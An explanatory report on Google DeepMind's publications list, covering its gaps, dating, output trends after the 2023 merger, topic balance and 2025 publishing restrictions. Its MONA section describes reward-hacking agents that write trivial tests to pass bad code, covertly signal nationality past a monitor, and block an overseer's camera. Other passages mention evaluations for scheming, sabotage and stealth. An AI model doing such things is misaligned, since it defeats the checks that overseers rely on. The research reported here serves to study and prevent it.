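# Google DeepMind's publications list as a record of its research

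## What is the publications list, and what does it leave out?

Google DeepMind is Google's main AI research laboratory. It began in 2010 as DeepMind, a company set up to work towards general AI when most people thought the idea far-fetched. Google bought the company in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023), and ran it separately from the Brain team, a second AI group inside Google Research. On 20 April 2023, Google announced that it would merge the two under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. Alba and Love (2023) reported the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In a note to staff published online the same day (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis wrote that the lab needed to work faster and simplify its decisions. He also announced a scientific board, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu,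 to oversee the direction of research.

On 6 December 2026, the *Publications* page on Google DeepMind's website listed 272 entries, introduced as "a selection of our recent research". The page includes no selection criteria and doesn't name the people who choose the entries. To judge what the lab works on from this list, it helps to know how entries are added, what their dates mean, and how much is missing.

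### What an entry contains

The list runs from newest to oldest, 30 entries to a page, and shows only a date and a title for each paper. Each title links to a separate page with more detail. One entry is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a safety paper about reward hacking, which is when an AI system finds a way to score well in training without doing what its designers wanted. *MONA* proposes a training method that stops an agent from learning multi-step reward hacks, even when its human overseers could not spot them. The entry's page gives the date (22 January 2025), the full title, the abstract, the seven authors and the venue, which is arXiv, the online archive where researchers post papers before or without peer review. Some entries also mark outside collaborators with an asterisk.

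Until at least February 2026, the list had 20 entries per page and showed the authors and venue under each title, so readers could see which papers had appeared in a journal or at a conference. On one page from August 2025, eight of the 20 entries listed arXiv as the venue. Readers now have to open each entry to find this information.

### How papers get onto the list

Stored copies of the page from the autumn of 2026 make it possible to watch the list grow. Google DeepMind had 265 entries on 14 October and the same number a week later|

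The total on Google DeepMind's page then rose to 268 by 9 November, 269 by 3 December and 272 by 6 December. Seven papers account for the whole increase.

| Entry | Date on the list | Last copy without it | First copy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or Rationalization? | 10 June 2026 | 21 October | 9 November |
| WeatherNext 3 | 3 September 2026 | 3 December | 6 December |
| Architectural Backdoors | 22 September 2026 | 21 October | 9 November |
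| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 27 October 2026 | 21 October | 9 November |
| PARDIG | 10 November 2026 | 3 December | 6 December |
| AutoHoney | 15 November 2026 | 3 December | 6 December |
| Video models are in-context learners | 29 November 2026 | 9 November | 3 December |

The delays vary a lot. The paper on video models took four days at most to reach the list, while *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, a study of moral reasoning in language models, took more than four months. Some of the delay might be in releasing the papers rather than listing them, if the lab dates a paper by when its researchers finished it. That explanation is weaker for WeatherNext 3, a weather forecasting model, because Google DeepMind's blog index has the announcement under September 2026 and the paper reached the list three months later.

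Older copies of the list point to a much larger backlog. In November 2025 Google DeepMind's list ran to eleven pages, with nine entries on the last, which at 20 to a page makes about 209 in all. The same calculation gives about 211 for February 2026. The list then gained about 54 entries by mid-October, but only 27 entries on the October list are dated 2026, so at least two dozen of the additions must have been papers from 2025 or earlier. A count of the lab's recent papers made in February would have been well short, which is a problem for any count of entries per year.

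All this suggests that people add papers by hand, in batches, when they get round to it. The titles and author lists also contain details that an automatic feed from a journal would be unlikely to produce. One of the December additions has a stray "1" in the middle of its title, probably a footnote mark. Several others run two words together ("forText-to-Image", "usingDeep"), as happens when someone copies a title that breaks across two lines of a PDF. Two author lists in the November 2025 copy include what look like account names, "jaylenp" and "diegolascasas".

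### What the dates mean

An entry's date can be the day a preprint went online, the day of a conference or the day a journal published the paper, and the list does not indicate which. The date on MONA's entry is that of a preprint. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) describes a search algorithm for puzzles such as Sokoban and the Rubik's cube. Its entry has the date 19 August 2023 and the venue IJCAI 2023, an AI conference held that month, but the paper was submitted to arXiv almost three months earlier, on 26 May.

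An entry's date can also be earlier than its venue's. RoboTAP, a paper on teaching robots from a few demonstrations, is dated August 2023, but its venue is ICRA 2024, a robotics conference in the following year. One of the two oldest entries, a paper on writing screenplays with language models, is dated 1 August 2023, but its venue is the 2022 edition of CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Either the date or the venue is presumably a mistake.

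Conference dates also bunch papers together. Google DeepMind's list has nine entries for 10 December 2023, at the start of that year's NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Many of those papers had probably been online for months. The dates are good enough to tell roughly when the lab was working on something, but they are a poor guide to the month a result became public, and around New Year they can put a paper in the wrong year.

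### Well-known papers, present and absent

The list includes some of the work that anyone following the lab would expect to find. It has the paper on GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, under November 2023. AlphaMissense, which predicts whether small genetic mutations are likely to cause disease, is on the list's last page, and Genie, which generates interactive environments, is on the page for early 2024.

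A good deal is not. None of the following has an entry under its paper's title in the months around its release:

- FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator to find new mathematical results (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*).
- GNoME, which predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures (*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*).
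- AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems at the level of the mathematical olympiad (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*).
- AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms by rewriting and testing code (*AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery*).

The list also omits the paper on AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. The paper does not appear in the entries for April to December 2025 or for 2026. The technical reports on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, are missing too, which is rather strange because the list includes smaller papers that build on Gemini. For example, it has a May 2024 entry for a paper on biomedical uses of Gemini, but none for the report on Gemini 1.5 from the same spring.

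The most notable safety paper missing from Google DeepMind's list is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out how the lab means to avoid severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper appeared on arXiv on 2 April 2025, but the list has entries for 1 April and 8 April and none between them. The lab published a blog post on its approach to AGI safety also on 2 April (Google DeepMind, 2025), so it was hardly hiding the subject.

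Google DeepMind has promoted work on its publications page that the list itself omits. In April 2024, the page showed news items above the entries about TacticAI, an assistant for football coaches; SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games; and AlphaGeometry. The list has no entry for any of the three papers in the months around those announcements.

Neither fame nor publication in a prestigious journal guarantees a paper a place on the list. AlphaMissense, which appeared in *Science*, is included, but FunSearch, GNoME and AlphaGeometry, which appeared in *Nature*, are not. Inclusion may depend on authors putting their own papers forward. This is a guess, but it fits the pattern better than selection by importance. Marcus Hutter, a theorist at the lab, has at least four entries, including a textbook and a paper he wrote alone for the journal *Entropy*. In October 2025 the list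 also included a paper from the European Lisp Symposium, but not the paper on AlphaFold 3, the lab's model of how proteins interact with other molecules.

### Papers from before the merger

The list starts at 1 August 2023, more than three months after the merger. It therefore omits anything the merged lab published in its first three months, as well as all of DeepMind's papers from before the merger, including those on the Go-playing system AlphaGo and the first versions of AlphaFold.

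DeepMind used to have its own website at deepmind.com. By April 2024, that address showed the new list, with the same line about a selection of recent research. It is unclear what became of the older catalogue. Google DeepMind's blog archive still has some material from that period, such as posts from around 2019 and 2020 on the game-playing systems AlphaStar and Agent57. But the publications list has no papers from before the merger, so it can't be used to compare the lab's output before and after.

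### Where to find the rest

The obvious place to look for most of the missing papers is arXiv or the journal that published them. The lab's blog is a useful index to the larger projects. Google DeepMind's directory of its site links to blog posts on FunSearch, GNoME, AlphaGeometry, AlphaEvolve and AlphaGenome, which are all missing from the publications list. The lab publishes its work on the Gemini models in technical reports, with separate safety reports on individual models covering severe risks.

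Google Research's *Publications* page is another place to check, particularly for the Brain team's work from its years in that division. It listed 11,943 items in November 2026, about 44 times as many as Google DeepMind's list. The two totals are not comparable, because Google Research covers subjects as far apart as chip design and wearable sensors, and its page includes papers still under review or due to appear in 2027. The page does show that a Google research division can maintain a catalogue much closer to complete.

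The blog of the lab's AGI Safety and Alignment Team is the best supplement to the list for safety research. Shah and Farquhar (2026) review about two years of the team's output in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. Four of the papers they name are on the list: MONA, two sets of tests for scheming and sabotage by AI models, and an evaluation of whether models can act stealthily. At least a dozen others are missing, including a roadmap for controlling AI agents that may be misaligned, a paper on probes that detect misuse of Gemini from the model's internal activity, and a proof that generally capable agents must learn a model of their world. Some of the missing papers are joint work with other organisations, which may be why nobody added them, but several are the team's own.

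Even together, these outlets would not give a complete record. Shah and Farquhar write that the team has not published most of its recent experiments on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, or most of its work on mitigations for severe risks. They give no reason, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the cause is unfinished work, commercial secrecy or the tighter publication rules that the press reported in 2025.

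## How did the volume of research change after the 2023 merger?

The publications list starts after the merger, so it doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison. Its entries fall from about 16 a month at first to about 3 a month in 2026. Taken at face value, this would mean the lab now publishes about a fifth as much as it did when the list began.

Other counts don't show a fall that large. Papers under the lab's name at the main machine learning conferences roughly tripled in the year after the merger, though most of that rise probably came from Brain's researchers changing their affiliation. Google as a whole had about as many papers at these conferences in 2025 as in 2022. The company's total has fallen since, but by much less than the number of new entries on the list has.

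### Entries by date

| Period | Entries | Entries per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2023 | 79 | 16 |
| January–April 2024 | 63 | 16 |
| May–December 2024 | 48 | 6 |
| 2025 | 48 | 4 |
| January–November 2026 | 34 | 3 |

These counts add up to the 272 entries that Google DeepMind listed on 6 December 2026, including 111 for all of 2024. They use the dates shown on the list. Each full page has 30 entries, so each period's total can be worked out from where it begins and ends on the list. Most of the pages come from an earlier copy of the list with 268 entries, and the four papers the lab added later are all dated 2026.

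The list held at about 16 entries a month until the end of April 2024, then dropped to 6. February 2024 alone has 30 entries, almost as many as the first eleven months of 2026.

The newest figures are too low because some papers take months to reach the list. This delay affects 2026 most, but it can't explain much of the earlier drop. The entries for May to December 2024 have had about two years to accumulate, and 2025 would need about 140 more entries to match the rate of early 2024. So from May 2024 the lab either produced far fewer papers or listed far fewer of them.

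### The lab's papers at conferences

Machine learning researchers present much of their work at three yearly conferences: ICLR in the spring, ICML in July and NeurIPS in December. From 2022 to 2024, the lab announced how many papers its researchers would present at each.

| Year | ICLR | ICML | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 | 30 | 47 |
| 2023 | 23 | over 80 | over 180 |
| 2024 | over 70 | over 80 | over 100 |

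Many of these papers had authors from outside DeepMind. DeepMind (2022) counted 10 collaborations among its 29 papers at ICLR 2022. DeepMind also counted 17 external collaborations among its 30 papers at ICML that summer, and 35 among its 47 at NeurIPS. The totals therefore measure how many papers the lab contributed to, which is not quite the same as how much research it did.

DeepMind (2023) announced its total number of papers for ICLR 2023 a week after the merger, still under its old name. The number jumped that July, when Google DeepMind (2023) announced more than 80 papers for ICML.

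The NeurIPS figures are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's 2023 total includes papers at workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside the main conference. Google DeepMind (2024) does not mention workshops when giving the 2024 total, and the lab's list of titles for that year appears to cover only the main conference. The apparent fall from 180 to 100 papers may be largely a change in what the lab counted. ICML is a better guide, and Google DeepMind announced more than 80 papers there in both 2023 and 2024.

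The lab's researchers presented more than 250 papers at the three 2024 conferences, which all took place between May and December. The list has 48 entries for those eight months, or 6 a month. Some of the 250 papers are listed under the earlier dates of their preprints, but the lab was clearly still publishing a lot after the list's rate dropped in May.

### How many conference papers reached the list

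Comparing the conference totals with the list shows how much is missing.

| Conference | Papers announced | Papers found on the list |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | over 180, including workshops | at least 13 |
| ICLR 2024 | over 70 | at least 13 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | about 96 titles | at least 9 |
| ICLR 2026 | over 95, for all of Google | at least 1 |
| ICML 2026 | over 130, for all of Google | at least 3 |

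Two older copies of Google DeepMind's list, which still showed venues, mark 12 entries as papers from NeurIPS 2023 or its workshops. A thirteenth is Tracr, a tool for testing methods of interpreting neural networks, which the lab presented at the conference but listed under September. The list probably includes others with earlier dates. But it has only 79 entries for August to December 2023, so even if all of them were NeurIPS papers, more than half of the 180 would be missing.

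Google DeepMind's *NeurIPS 2024* (2024) names the lab's papers at the conference, so they can be compared with the publications list title by title. Some of the nine matches are on the publications list under an earlier title. *Fractal Patterns May Unravel the Intelligence in Next-Token Prediction*, for example, had become the more cautious *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* by the conference. The conference page also has irregularities. A few pairs of titles have the same authors and the same poster slot, so they are probably one paper under two names, and one entry has a time slot in July.

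The best evidence that Google DeepMind now lists a smaller share of its papers comes from ICLR. Google DeepMind (2024) announced more than 70 papers for the 2024 conference. Older copies of the list mark 11 entries as ICLR 2024 papers, and two more entries, on 3D scenes and on writing code, are among the highlights in the lab's announcement, for a total of 13, or nearly a fifth of the papers announced. Two years later, Google Research's *Google at ICLR 2026* (2026) named more than 95 papers from across the company. The list has one clear match, *Dynamic Reflections*, a study of how video models represent what they see, and there may be a few more among the entries from early 2026. Even if only half of those 95 papers came from Google DeepMind, the lab listed a much smaller share than in 2024.

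Staff may simply have been more diligent about the list when it was new. Whatever the reason, much of the fall seems to be due to a smaller share of papers being listed, and it's impossible to tell from the list alone how much, if any, is due to a fall in research.

### What the change of affiliation did

The merger put Google Brain and DeepMind researchers under one name. A Brain researcher who published with a Google affiliation in early 2023 could be publishing as Google DeepMind by the end of the year. This change of affiliation would raise the lab's total and lower the total for the rest of Google, even if nobody wrote more papers than before.

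ICML 2023 took place during this change. Google DeepMind explained that researchers had submitted many of the papers before the merger. Its post would feature those submitted under a DeepMind affiliation, and Google Research's blog would include those under a Brain affiliation. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2023* (2023) announced over 120 papers and directed readers to Google DeepMind's blog for that lab's papers.

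It is unclear which papers the lab counted in its "more than 80" at ICML, but they probably included work by former Brain staff. If the lab counted only papers submitted as DeepMind, the old company had nearly tripled its ICML papers in a year. That seems unlikely, because it had presented fewer papers at ICLR that spring than the spring before. If the 80 did include work by former Brain staff, Google's 120 would include some of the same papers.

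Adding the two sides together gets round most of the problem:

| Year | All of Google at ICLR | All of Google at ICML |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | just under 130 | over 130 |
| 2023 | over 120 | over 200 |
| 2024 | no total | over 165 |
| 2025 | over 125 | over 140 |
| 2026 | over 95 | over 130 |

Up to 2024, each total is the lab's figure plus the figure for the rest of Google. Armato (2022), in *Google at ICLR 2022*, reported nearly 100 papers for that conference. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2022* (2022) and *Google at ICLR 2023* (2023) each reported over 100. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2024* (2024) put its share at more than 85, down from over 120 the year before, as one would expect once Brain's papers were counted under the lab. From 2025, Google Research's announcements cover the whole company, including Google DeepMind.

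The sums are rough because most of the figures are rounded and papers with authors at both Google and DeepMind count twice. DeepMind's post on ICLR 2022 highlighted one such paper, written with Google Research. The sums also depend on Google's earlier figures leaving out DeepMind's papers, as the ICML 2023 figure seems mostly to have done.

Google's ICLR total was about the same in 2022, 2023 and 2025, while the figure under the lab's own name tripled between 2023 and 2024. A change of affiliation would produce this pattern. The ICML totals are less steady, but they peak in 2023, the year when double counting is most likely. On this evidence, the merger moved papers from one name to another and had little effect on how many Google presented.

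### Outside counts

The available counts from outside Google also have problems. COKI, a project that tracks open access to research, lists about 1,400 publications for the lab from 2002 to 2025 on its page *Google DeepMind (United Kingdom)*. DeepMind didn't exist until 2010, so either some of those papers belong to someone else or the database has credited the lab with work its researchers did before they joined.

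COKI also seems to miss many conference papers. Its chart of publications per year stops at 220, which suggests that no year had many more than that. Yet the lab presented over 250 papers at just three conferences in 2024. The count seems to lean towards journals and the life sciences. COKI found 239 of the publications in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, and only 346 on arXiv, where most machine learning papers appear. Because the record is for the UK lab, papers by former Brain staff in the United States may be listed under another heading. A rise or fall in COKI's yearly numbers would therefore be weak evidence of the merger's effect.

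Before the merger, Analytics India Magazine's *Top 8 research papers by DeepMind in 2022 (till date)* (2022) reported that DeepMind had published 34 papers in four months, or eight to nine a month. That is about half the rate of entries on the list between August 2023 and April 2024, and nearly three times the rate for 2026. These differences can't be read as changes in output, because the later figures include Brain's researchers and come from a list that was never complete. The magazine's figure may also be incomplete, as DeepMind had 29 papers at ICLR alone that spring.

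### Signs of a decline since 2024

The company-wide totals suggest some decline in the last two years. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2025* (2025) announced over 140 papers, down from a combined total of about 165 the year before, and its *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) announced over 130. The drop at ICLR was larger, about a quarter, from over 125 papers in Google Research's *Google at ICLR 2025* (2025) to over 95 a year later. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) listed over 175 papers for the whole company, but the lab's earlier figures for that conference are too inconsistent to compare with it.

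Google's share of the field has fallen more clearly. Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026) reports that the conference accepted more than 6,500 papers, so Google had a part in about 2% of them. Paper Digest's *NeurIPS 2022 Highlights* (2022) counted more than 2,900 papers at that conference, which DeepMind described at the time as the largest in the field. ICML 2022 was presumably smaller. If so, Google's 130 or so papers at ICML 2022 were at least 4% of the total, and its share has since fallen by at least half. The drop partly reflects how many other people now submit papers, and it doesn't mean that Google's researchers are doing less.

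Google DeepMind's share of the decline is harder to work out, because the company's totals don't separate the lab from Google Research. In 2024 the lab had about 80 papers at ICML and Google Research had about 85. If they still split the total evenly in 2026, the lab had about 65. If Google Research held steady at 85, the lab had about 45, a fall of more than 40%. If many of the 2024 papers were joint work and therefore counted twice, the lab's number may hardly have changed. The tighter publication rules reported in 2025 may have caused a real decline, but their effect can't be distinguished in these totals from that of staff moving to products or papers going to other venues. All of these estimated falls are smaller than the one on the publications list, where the monthly rate dropped by two-thirds between 2024 and 2026.

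## What balance does the list show between capabilities, safety and ethics?

More than half of the 2026 entries on Google DeepMind's list are about safety, ethics or society, up from about a tenth for August to December 2023. The number of safety and ethics entries per month has hardly changed. Their share rose because there were fewer entries on other subjects, above all capabilities research, which went from about 12 entries a month to one.

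### How the entries divide

The counts below put each paper into one of four groups, going by its title:

- **Technical safety** is work on making AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse or attack, and on testing them for dangerous behaviour. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, counts if the title presents it as the paper's purpose.
- **Ethics and society** is work on the moral, social, economic and policy questions that AI raises.
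- **Applications to science** covers papers whose problem comes from another field, such as weather forecasting, neuroscience or mathematics.
- **Capabilities and general machine learning** takes everything else, from robotics to the theory of learning algorithms.

| Group | Aug–Dec 2023 | Per month | Jan–Nov 2026 | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and general machine learning | 59 | 11.8 | 12 | 1.1 |
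| Applications to science | 12 | 2.4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Technical safety | 5 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Ethics and society | 3 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Total | 79 | 15.8 | 34 | 3.1 |

The list has 8 safety and ethics papers for five months of 2023 and 19 for eleven months of 2026, a rise from 1.6 a month to 1.7. If Google DeepMind had kept listing capabilities and science papers at the 2023 rate, there would be about 156 of them for 2026 instead of 15, and the 19 safety and ethics papers would make up 11% of the total, compared with 10% in 2023.

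Few of Google's recent conference papers appear on the list, so the lack of capabilities papers is not a sign that the lab stopped that work. People who work on safety and ethics may be keener to add their papers. The lab may also be holding back more of its capabilities research, as the press reported in 2025.

### Borderline cases

A title is a rough guide to a paper, and about a dozen of these papers could reasonably go in another group. The 2023 safety count includes Tracr, the tool for testing interpretability methods. It leaves out a paper on influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model, and one on probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, though both could also count as interpretability. *Assessing LLMs on Climate Information* is in ethics and society because it deals with what the public learns from AI, but it could equally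 be classed as an ordinary test of accuracy.

Evaluation papers from 2026 are also hard to classify. *ProEval*, on finding failures in generative AI and estimating its performance, is in the capabilities group because its title doesn't mention harm. *From AGI to ASI*, on the step from AGI to superintelligence, is in the same group but might be largely about risk. A paper comparing how humans and AI bargain is in the ethics and society group, but it could simply be a study of what models can do.

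Applying a stricter or a looser rule to both periods gives a range:

| Rule for safety and ethics | Aug–Dec 2023 | Jan–Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases only | 6 (8%) | 14 (41%) |
| Main count | 8 (10%) | 19 (56%) |
| All borderline cases included | 12 (15%) | 22 (65%) |

The share rises steeply under every rule. The monthly rate rises from 1.2 to 1.3 under the strict rule but falls from 2.4 to 2.0 under the loose one, so it's hard to say whether the lab now lists slightly more or slightly less of this work.

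The 2026 figures can also shift quickly. Two of the three science papers are the weather papers that Google DeepMind added in early December.

The subjects of the safety group have changed more than its size. The 2023 entries include a theoretical paper on debate as a way to oversee AI and one on perverse incentives in training from human feedback. None of that year's titles mentions scheming or sabotage, but four of the ten safety papers from 2026 test models for scheming, sabotage or stealth. Another four are about finding harmful outputs or working out how different people judge them.

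### What the safety papers study

MONA, from January 2025, falls outside both periods but is a good example of technical safety research. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, usually to maximise the sum of present and future rewards. The model can therefore learn to take an early step whose only use is to make a later reward easier to get, even if its designers would object to the whole plan.

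Farquhar and colleagues remove this incentive by training each action only on the reward it earns at that step. In reinforcement learning terms, this means setting the discount factor, which controls how much future rewards count, to zero. This alone could leave the model poor at long tasks, so an overseer adds a second score for how useful each action looks for what comes next. The model then maximises the immediate reward plus this approval. The overseer has to give approval without seeing how the action turns out, so the model gains only from plans that make sense to the overseer in advance.

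The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A version of Gemini wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which earned high rewards for bad code. With MONA it earned less reward during training but did better on a separate set of proper tests.
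- **Judging loans.** The model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decision.
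- **Moving blocks.** In a simple grid world, the agent was meant to push one block into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the task. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both blocks for extra reward. MONA's agent did not.

These tests are small and artificial. In the coding test, the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The loan test also showed how easily the protection can fail. The hidden hints came back when the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model went on to decide.

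MONA also can't stop a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. It may also reduce performance, because a model trained this way won't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled top Go players before they saw how good it was. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

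Other safety papers on the list are closer to social science. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked who gets to decide that an AI-generated image is harmful. They built a dataset called DIVE from 1,000 prompt-image pairs that had divided earlier raters. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs on how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought others would find them.

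The groups differed slightly. A randomly chosen woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 57% for Black and White raters and 50.3% for the youngest and oldest age bands. The gender and ethnicity figures fell to 52% and 53% when people judged what others would find harmful.

Combining demographic characteristics showed more than considering them one at a time. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12, and Black raters aged 18 to 27 scored about 1.4. This supports the case for recruiting raters from specific groups, but it is weaker support for treating demographics as a stand-in for a person's views, because raters disagreed a great deal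 overall.

DIVE would go in the safety group under the rule above because it tests the output of AI systems for harm, but its main question is partly political. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sit even closer to the border. They argue that testing a model in isolation cannot show whether it is safe, because harm also depends on who uses it and where. They propose evaluating systems at three layers, and illustrate them with misinformation:

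1. **Capability:** how likely is the system to produce false statements?
2. **Human interaction:** do people believe them, given who they are and how the product labels its output?
3. **Systemic impact:** what happens to public knowledge and trust in the media when many people use the system?

Weidinger and colleagues borrow this approach from safety engineering, which moved from checking parts one by one to studying how people and machines fail together. They found that most safety evaluation was still at the first layer. Their paper is counted above under ethics and society because two of its three layers are about people and institutions. Counting it under safety instead would not change the combined total.

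### What the ethics and society papers study

The nine ethics and society entries from 2026 cover a wide range of work, including moral philosophy. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) draws on human rights and beneficence, the duty to do good, to argue that technological breakthroughs, including advanced AI, should benefit everyone.

Two others are about consciousness. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that running a program could never make an AI system conscious. The target is computational functionalism, the view that consciousness comes from the right pattern of computation, whatever the machine is made of. The argument runs roughly as follows:

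1. Physical processes are continuous. A chip has voltages, and nothing in the physics alone makes one voltage a "1" and another a "0".
2. Somebody has to divide those processes into a finite set of meaningful symbols before they count as computation.
3. Doing so takes a mind that already has experiences.
4. Computation therefore depends on consciousness and can't be what produces it.

On this view a computer can simulate a conscious mind without being one. Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but because of its physical make-up, not its program. If the argument works, we could settle whether today's AI has experiences without waiting for a full theory of consciousness.

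The weak point is the second step. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a film of a brain isn't conscious, and neither is a table of answers that an observer chooses to interpret as a mind. But it holds that a physical system can have a computational organisation that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, because it lies in how the system's parts affect each other and how they would respond to interference. If so, an artificial system with the right organisation could be conscious. The two sides disagree about whether the computation exists in the machine itself or only in an observer's interpretation, and neither can settle this by testing what a chatbot says.

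The paper also shows why an entry on the list shouldn't be read as the lab's position. Lerchner states that the findings do not reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

Economics is a third theme. The list includes *Economic Policy for AGI*, dated 16 September 2026, and a study of whether retraining American workers made them less exposed to automation. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) had already reported in January that the lab was hiring a Chief AGI Economist in London, and quoted the lab calling the economy one of the "least understood" questions about a world with AGI. Two or three papers are too few to tell whether economics has become a large programme.

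### How other researchers have counted safety papers

Two outside studies have tried to measure safety research across several labs, using very different definitions.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. A paper qualified if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked there. The count included DeepMind's papers from before its merger with Google Brain, but not Google Brain's.

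The study found 80 papers in 31 months, an average of just under 0.9 a month for each lab. Technical safety entries appear on Google DeepMind's list at close to that rate in both periods, but the match is partly luck. The four 2026 papers on raters and harmful outputs would probably not have met the study's definition, and excluding them would cut the list's rate to about 0.5 a month.

Delaney and colleagues' study is now useful mainly as history. In its sample, 39% of papers were about improving human feedback and 24% about interpretability. Safety evaluations made up 11%, or nine papers from all three labs in two and a half years. Google DeepMind's list has four papers from 2026 alone that test for scheming, sabotage or stealth. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have good reasons to develop such tests, since regulators were starting to ask for them and passing them helps a company's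 reputation.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has a much wider scope. It classes as safety and reliability research 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Its definition includes bias, privacy, policy and the effects of products already in use. The study used keywords to find candidates and a language model to sort them.

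Strauss and colleagues credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, to avoid counting joint papers several times. By this count, Google DeepMind had 969 generative AI papers, far more than any other company, and more safety papers than any of the six universities. The 969 papers include Google's as well as DeepMind's, so they cover much more than the lab's work. The researchers also found that generative AI publications fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, especially steeply at Google DeepMind.

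Safety and reliability made up 16% of generative AI research at the five companies and 12% at the universities. The two groups on Google DeepMind's list that come closest to this definition made up 10% of entries in 2023 and 56% in 2026. The 2023 figure is plausible beside the 16% because it is a share of all the lab's subjects, not only generative AI. The 2026 figure is so much higher that it probably reflects which papers reach the list more than what the lab researches.

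Strauss and colleagues also found that company researchers had largely left ethics and bias to academics, and that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. The list has plenty of recent work on ethics, but it gives some support to the second finding, since none of the 2026 titles mentions medicine, finance, misinformation or copyright.

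### Papers are a poor measure of effort

The main objection to all these counts is that they weight every paper equally, though papers vary enormously in size. Lerchner's essay on consciousness has one author, while DIVE has 13, and paying its raters $22.50 each would have cost over $14,000. The counts would also miss a team that spent a year on safety work for a product and published nothing.

Dividing credit among authors helps a little. Nine of DIVE's 13 authors gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, so the lab would get about 0.7 of a paper for it. But this method gives somebody who spent a week on a paper the same credit as somebody who spent a year.

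Citations are another option and pick out influential work, but they favour older papers and can badly mislead when one paper's citations are missing. Strauss and colleagues note that their data left out the citations of an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, and they credited OpenAI with only 17,709 in total.

Neither method can find work that a lab never released. Delaney and colleagues point out that this probably affects some subjects more than others. Publishing research on how to defend a model can help attackers get round the defences, and some safety techniques also make a model more useful, which gives a company a reason to keep them from competitors. They tried to allow for this by considering how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, products and dealings with regulators. This gives a reasonable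 guess at where unpublished work might be, but doesn't show how much there is.

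## What was reported in 2025 about tighter rules on publishing?

On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish their work. It said that papers now faced stricter vetting and needed several approvals, and that some papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo. The lab acknowledged a change of policy, so the rules almost certainly became tighter. The number of papers they delayed or stopped is unknown.

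### What researchers told the newspaper

The claims in the report had different numbers of people behind them:

- Seven current and former researchers described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the aim was to protect the lab's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).
- Three former researchers said the lab was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or make Gemini look weak beside models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).
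- One current researcher couldn't imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper now, and one former researcher said the company had come to care more about products than about research for the public good. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, quotes both.
- Researchers also said the lab had held back work that showed its own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* doesn't give a number for these claims.

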